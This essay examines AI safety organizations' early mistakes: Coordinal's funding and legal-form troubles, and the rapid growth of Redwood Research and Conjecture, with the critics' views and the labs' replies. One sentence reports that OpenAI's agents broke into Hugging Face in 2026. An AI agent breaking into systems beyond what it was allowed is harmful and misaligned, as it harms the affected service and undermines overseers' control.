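A larger team doesn't necessarily divide the work evenly. AISafety.com had four people, but Elverlin did a disproportionate share of the work and later saw this as a warning sign he had missed. Partnerships worked better elsewhere in the Catalyze cohort. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest* still named both founders after their first project. Dhyani was Luthien's only founder at first, but Wofford later joined him and was there to look after the software when Dhyani left.

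### Inventing numbers for funders

Some funders want an estimate of how much a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Mehta thought such estimates were meaningless for alignment work and refused to make them up. He now blames his ego for the refusal and thinks he probably should have made them up.

A commenter rejected this lesson, arguing that people may refuse to invent numbers for reasons other than ego, since the numbers are arbitrary and nobody has reason to think them precise enough to guide a decision. Mehta sympathized, but replied that one potential funder had turned him down specifically because he had no estimate. He thought funders need some way to compare costs and benefits, and restated his lesson, calling an estimate a compromise worth making to get the resources he needed.

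Elverlin's figures illustrate the commenter's point. In November 2021, he and his colleagues gave their startup a 20% chance of success, while in their application to the Long-Term Future Fund they estimated a 60% chance of failure. The estimates may date from different months, but a funder could hardly have relied on either.

The commenter is right about what such numbers are worth, and Mehta may be right that leaving them out costs money. Founders can often address both concerns by estimating things that someone can check later, such as the cost of repeating an experiment or the hours a tool saves. If a funder insists on an estimate of risk reduction, founders can show its assumptions and how much the result changes with each one.

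### What founders could control

Some of Coordinal's difficulties came from funders. Mehta describes waiting six months for decisions, with no contact, while spending $5,000 a month of his savings. One such wait cost him $30,000, as much as the computing for his benchmark results. Dhyani described donations as a way to buy time for concentrated work instead of fundraising. Mehta wants funders to support a team for at least 6 to 12 months at a time.

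The Long-Term Future Fund rejected Coordinal because it had applied as a company. Thibodeau had told the fund two weeks earlier that Coordinal was switching to a nonprofit, but that was too late, and Coordinal had to wait for the next round. He had found no public mention of a rule against applying as a company. The same fund had supported Elverlin's startup, so the rule may have been new or less strict than it sounded.

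The founders made this problem worse by changing their minds about legal form. Thibodeau's original project was a public benefit corporation. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (Thibodeau, 2025), he wrote that they had been moving towards a nonprofit for two months but were reconsidering. They then set up a company, and after the October split Mehta no longer wanted to follow commercial incentives, partly because investors mostly wanted security products. Luthien also changed form, but investors paid for all of the company's work and the nonprofit's donations stayed separate.

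Mehta could also have run the benchmark earlier, found researchers to test the platform and turned down side projects. These changes might not have saved Coordinal, since Claude Code would still have improved, but he would probably have known sooner whether to continue.

A founder can still raise money after closing a project. Manifund lists $170,470 in donations to Dhyani for Luthien. Within months of his leaving, it lists another $205,075 for his next project, which studies how people and AI systems might cooperate.

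### Early signs of trouble

- **The result that funders need keeps moving back.** Coordinal expected to persuade larger funders within three months, but Mehta produced his benchmark results almost a year later.
- **An AI company releases a rough version of the product.** Claude Code's early growth already undermined Luthien's design, well before Dhyani left.
- **Customers are happy, but the research isn't advancing.** AISafety.com's first contract brought in money and no useful data.
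- **One person does most of the work, whatever the size of the team.** This was true of Elverlin with three colleagues and of Mehta with one or none.
- **The legal form changes with each new hope of funding.** Coordinal lost a grant round this way.
- **The same doubts about a partnership return.** In January 2026, Mehta recognized the feeling he had had before the October split, and this time he acted on it within weeks.

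## Early mistakes in organizations that grew fast

Redwood Research and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, each received about $10 million early on and hired quickly. In 2023, a group of anonymous critics argued that both had grown before they had a research agenda that worked.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a criticism of Redwood, appeared at the end of March, and the same group published one of Conjecture in June. The group included one senior and one junior safety researcher. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. They sent each organization a draft before publishing.

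The table shows what is known about each organization's money and staff. Most of the figures come from the critics.

| Year | Redwood's money | Redwood's researchers | Conjecture's money | Conjecture's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10 million grant | 6–15 over two years | Unknown | 4 late in the year |
| 2022 | $10 million grant | 6–15 over two years | About $10 million, mostly investment | 8 in March |
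| 2023 | Unknown | 10 in March | No new round known by June | At least 22 by June |
| 2026 | $36 million grant reported, date unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Redwood's first two agendas

Open Philanthropy made both of the early grants, the first when Redwood had little to show except its founders' reputations. About a third of the money paid for Constellation, an office Redwood ran for safety organizations and funders, leaving roughly $7 million a year for Redwood's own work.

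Redwood's first project used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it on them. The team wanted a language model that, as far as anyone could tell, never continued a text with somebody getting hurt. In September 2022, staff reported that they had fallen well short. The model still failed, even on randomly chosen prompts. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* quotes Buck Shlegeris, who later became chief executive, as saying the project "went kind of surprisingly badly".

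Redwood then concentrated on interpretability and also ran training camps for people new to the field. The first, a three-week course in December 2021, had 40 participants, according to Longterm Wiki. A later programme gave interpretability projects to junior researchers, 30 to 50 of them according to the critics and 10 to 15 according to the wiki. By the time of the critique, Redwood was already moving away from this kind of interpretability, and the critics doubted that training so many people in it had been worthwhile. They had also heard that many of the projects failed for lack of mentoring.

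*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* blamed Redwood's two changes of direction partly on a shortage of senior machine learning researchers. Hundreds of academics had spent almost a decade trying to make models resist adversarial inputs, with little success. The critics thought Redwood could have saved time and money by reading more of this work and talking to the people who did it. They also reported that several people had lost their jobs with each change of agenda, and that around ten people had left in total.

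By one calculation, Redwood had 3.5 times as much money each year as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group in Berkeley, without producing 3.5 times as much research. The ratio overstates the difference in funding because it seems to include the money for the office. Without that money, Redwood's budget was a little over twice CHAI's.

### What Redwood's leaders and advisers answered

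Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said that Redwood's most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly. This had strained its fairly inexperienced managers, and he felt bad that some staff had had an unexpectedly bad time as a result. He thought the underlying cause was that Redwood hadn't worked out exactly what kind of research it wanted to produce.

Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this more than once. He went ahead because he feared that waiting for a very clear plan would slow Redwood's learning and keep people from contributing. By 2023 he thought he had been wrong. His reply is better evidence than the critique because he signed it and had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that he had ignored his main funder's advice.

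Thomas rejected some of the other criticisms. He said the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting the adversarial training project. He also thought the critics had undervalued Redwood's method for testing whether an explanation of a network's behaviour is correct. One reader noticed that he hadn't addressed the shortage of senior researchers or the conflicts of interest with Redwood's funder.

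Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood and later co-founded Transluce, defended the choice of project. He pointed out that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight if it fails, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful ones. In his view, Redwood's mistake was taking too long to find out that its methods weren't working. After the first paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem before giving up, when one or two months should have been enough. It lost a few weeks of that time to a difficulty other researchers already knew about.

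The critics largely agreed that the problem was worth working on, but thought the team needed a new idea before starting. Steinhardt's version is more useful to a founder because a team can decide at the start what result it needs by the end of the second month, even though nobody can know in advance which ambitious project will work.

The most serious complaints concerned how Redwood treated its staff. The critics had heard that people lost their jobs with little warning, that burnout was frequent, and that one work trial lasted four months. They relied on confidential conversations, so outsiders can't check the details. One former employee replied that their experience had been awful. Another person had learned from an automated email that their contract had ended early, but later attributed this to a communication problem. The critics had also heard that Redwood was introducing feedback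 or two months' notice before dismissals.

### Redwood's later reputation

In his essay *There should be more AI safety orgs*, published a few months after this dispute, Marius Hobbhahn called Redwood a mostly successful experiment. He thought it had at least produced many talented safety researchers, and that its research might also be valuable. He didn't want funders to become more cautious because of Redwood. He had an interest in this conclusion, since he had just founded Apollo and was asking funders to support more new organizations.

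Some evidence supports his point about people. A member of ARC's evaluations team, which became METR, said that Redwood's training and recruitment had been the team's largest source of hires. Three employees and two people on work trials had come that way, and the team had also used Redwood's office while it was getting started. The team member was socially close to Redwood but still thought its management had made avoidable mistakes.

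The critics asked how much research Redwood produced for its money, while Hobbhahn also counted what its former trainees and staff went on to do elsewhere. A funder concerned with the whole field should include that later work. However, a training programme could have trained many of the same people without hiring and then losing ten staff.

Redwood recovered, and its later research has focused on how people can safely use AI systems they don't fully trust. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organization after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan reports that Redwood's $36 million grant came from Coefficient Giving. The grant alone is weak evidence of quality, because Coefficient, under its former name, had close ties to Redwood from the start, and one of its chief executives had a seat on Redwood's board. OpenAI's choice is better evidence, because the company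 had no earlier investment in Redwood to justify.

### Conjecture's first eight months

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a company because they thought investment would let them expand quickly. It started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, according to its retrospective from that November (Conjecture, 2022). The table summarizes Conjecture's own assessment of its work over the next eight months.

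| Project | Conjecture's verdict |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A new way to divide up a network's internal activity, with negligible practical use so far |
| Theory of language models | Months of work for one popular essay, which experienced researchers didn't find helpful |
| Study of how alignment research should work | Clarified the company's strategy, but mostly showed why alignment is hard |
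| Refine, an incubator for independent researchers | Five participants learned about the field but produced no radically different agendas |
| Policy on keeping dangerous findings secret | No other organization publicly adopted one |
| Software for running large models | Comparable to that of large industry laboratories, but only a means to an end |

During the same months, the company raised money, recruited staff and became the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes. It concluded that most of its work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Few organizations could meet that standard after eight months, and the founders said they had deliberately chosen a high one.

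Conjecture decided to concentrate on one agenda and to replace long projects with short experiments. Its interpretability team had already switched to short experiments, and Conjecture says it learned more in the last two months than in the first six. The founders also regretted how they had raised money. Senior staff had spent much of their time on established safety donors, and the company had spent a few months making its research easier for those donors to understand. The founders wished they had started developing products and seeking venture capital sooner.

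The retrospective ended with an invitation to apply for at least nine open jobs, so Conjecture was recruiting for a new agenda while still writing it up.

That agenda was "cognitive emulation", building AI systems that solve problems through limited, humanlike steps instead of methods people can't follow. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. The two people who wrote the popular essay on language models had left in late 2022.

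### The criticism of Conjecture and its response

The anonymous critics judged Conjecture more harshly than Redwood. They thought its published research as a whole fell below the standard of an academic workshop paper because it made confident claims with little evidence. They considered the leaders too inexperienced to mentor so many researchers. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, the first of which was a transcription tool, and worried that investors would push the company towards making AI more capable. They also alleged that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to funders and officials, but their sources for this were confidential.

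They argued that a research organization should stay small until it has a promising agenda, just as a startup should stay small until it knows customers want its product. They expected growth to make it harder for Conjecture to change direction. The company still changed direction within its first year, but because it had grown, more people had joined to do work it no longer wanted.

Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" that dealt with outdated plans and hid details it needed to reply. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It attributed the hostility partly to a strategic disagreement, because it opposed the leading AI companies' attempts to build superintelligence and criticized other safety groups for supporting them. Conjecture offered to debate its critics but declined to answer them point by point, so it never addressed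 whether it had hired too fast. The critics made their tone more neutral and removed some details of Conjecture's growth plans.

A commenter objected that judging ambitious research by its early output is unfair, because such research produces little until it produces something important. This is a good defence of weak results after eight months, but it does little to justify hiring more than a dozen people in the meantime, since a small team costs much less while it waits for a breakthrough.

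According to the critics, Conjecture's growth had slowed by mid-2023 because it couldn't raise enough money. Its current size and research agenda are unconfirmed, so its early growth can't be judged by how the company turned out.

### How early growth causes problems

**Hiring before testing the agenda** makes a failed idea more expensive. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year and a team takes six months too long to abandon an idea. The delay costs $300,000 with three researchers and $1.5 million with 15, and the larger organization then has to retrain or dismiss people it hired for the old agenda. A larger team may discover the problem sooner if it can try several methods at once, which was roughly Thomas's original reasoning. But that only helps if someone coordinates the attempts and knows when to stop.

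Conjecture had a related problem. Eight people started the company, and within eight months it was pursuing at least six projects while also raising money and hiring. Its founders still believed that the field should try many approaches, but decided that an organization with limited money had to choose among them. Separate organizations can each have a leader who focuses almost entirely on one approach, while a young company that tries several has to divide the attention of the same few founders.

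As a team grows, the supervision each person gets shrinks faster than most founders probably expect. Suppose one experienced researcher leads a team and works 40 hours a week. Fundraising and other fixed duties take eight hours, and each colleague adds half an hour of hiring, pay and other administration. The lead divides the remaining time equally among the colleagues.

| Team size, including the lead | Hours left for supervision | Supervision per colleague each week |
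|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| 10 | 27.5 | 3.1 hours |
| 15 | 25 | 1.8 hours |
| 25 | 20 | 50 minutes |

The team becomes five times as large, and each person gets a ninth as much supervision. Fifty minutes is enough for a weekly meeting, but it leaves no time to read someone's code or notice that an experiment can't answer the question it was meant to answer.

Making some of the staff managers may not give a fast-growing organization enough good supervisors. If a good supervisor can look after four people, a team of 25 needs five supervisors. A team that grows from 5 to 25 in two years needs all five original members to become good supervisors in that time. If two of them leave, the other three can support a team of only 15, including themselves. Experienced managers are scarce across the field, so the organization can't easily hire replacements and will probably promote people who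 know little more than those they supervise.

Resolution plans to grow even faster, but to hire people who need little mentoring. That should make supervision easier, though Resolution could still hire for an agenda that later fails.

Weak outside review lets mistakes last longer. By March 2023, Redwood had two papers accepted at academic conferences and had left many other projects unpublished. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* suggested this was partly because Open Philanthropy's staff knew Redwood's leaders and worked in the same office, so Redwood didn't need to publish to keep its main funder informed. The critics estimated that writing up a project takes 10–20% of the total effort, or two weeks to a month for a five-month project. That is about as long as Redwood lost on the difficulty that other researchers already understood.

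Conjecture, by contrast, regretted polishing its publications too much. Both organizations needed early criticism from specialists, which a rough draft can attract. Apollo similarly wished it had appointed official advisers sooner.

Turnover makes these problems worse. When people leave, they take their knowledge of unfinished work with them, and the same few senior staff have to train their replacements. Two people who wrote the report on Redwood's method for testing explanations had left by the time of the critique. Many people who leave take jobs at other safety organizations, so the field keeps some of what they know, but some may leave the field altogether, especially if they burned out.

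### Whether funders were too cautious

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS worries about the opposite mistake, complaining that grantmakers have limited the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepts that this can be right in particular cases, but he thinks it makes founders doubt that anyone will fund ambitious plans, so fewer people try. He mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against rapidly expanding the field because this would lower its quality. Leading AI companies, which apparently didn't share this concern, then grew two- to threefold each year.

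If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, an organization that spends two years growing carefully may produce its best work too late, which is another risk of caution that Kidd doesn't mention. A careful funder may also never discover what a founder could have done with a larger team.

Cotra's reasons for caution about seed grants also apply to rapid growth, which can cause complications and take up grantmakers' limited time. One commenter argued that Redwood had probably taken up far more of Open Philanthropy's staff time than most grants did, and that this time might have gone to promising academics the funder had turned down.

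Redwood is a poor example of a funder holding an organization back. Open Philanthropy advised it to grow more slowly but still gave it $20 million in two years. If anything, this suggests that organizations can easily ignore advice that comes without conditions. Conjecture fits Kidd's complaint better, because established safety donors gave it much less than it asked for. Despite their caution, the company grew by hiring with investors' money, and it came under more pressure to sell products. A donor who refuses to pay for growth should therefore consider who else might pay for it and what they will want in return.

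Funders can also promise money in stages. For example, a donor could pay for five people for a year and commit to paying for 15 if the team achieves an agreed result. The founder can then plan for growth without hiring too early. Part of Resolution's $160 million grant already depends on its hiring and computing needs, although this ties the money to size rather than results.

### Which mistake costs more

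Critics of Redwood Research thought it could have produced at least as much research with $4–8 million over two years as it did with the roughly $14 million it had for its own work. If they were right, growing too fast wasted $6–10 million and harmed the people who lost jobs or burned out. That is a lot of money for a young organization, but modest compared with the later grant of $36 million. Redwood's recovery shows that an organization can survive this mistake if its funder is patient. The early growth may still not have helped, because a smaller Redwood might have found its later agenda sooner.

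Nobody has a similar estimate for growing too slowly. Timaeus began with $142,000, and a larger grant might have brought its results forward by a year or caused the same troubles Redwood had. The two critiques don't show which is more likely, because they only covered organizations that had received more than $10 million a year, which excluded any that stayed small because funders refused to let them grow.

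What an organization would lose by waiting is a better guide to when it should grow. If its agenda is untested, it loses little by keeping the team small for a few months, and may avoid hiring the wrong people. If the agenda has already produced good results and several people are ready to supervise, waiting delays useful work and teaches the founders much less. Redwood and Conjecture both had untested agendas when they hired most of their staff. Kidd's complaint is strongest for organizations that already have good results and supervisors, but a funder who gives Redwood's experience too much weight could easily treat them as if they were untested too.
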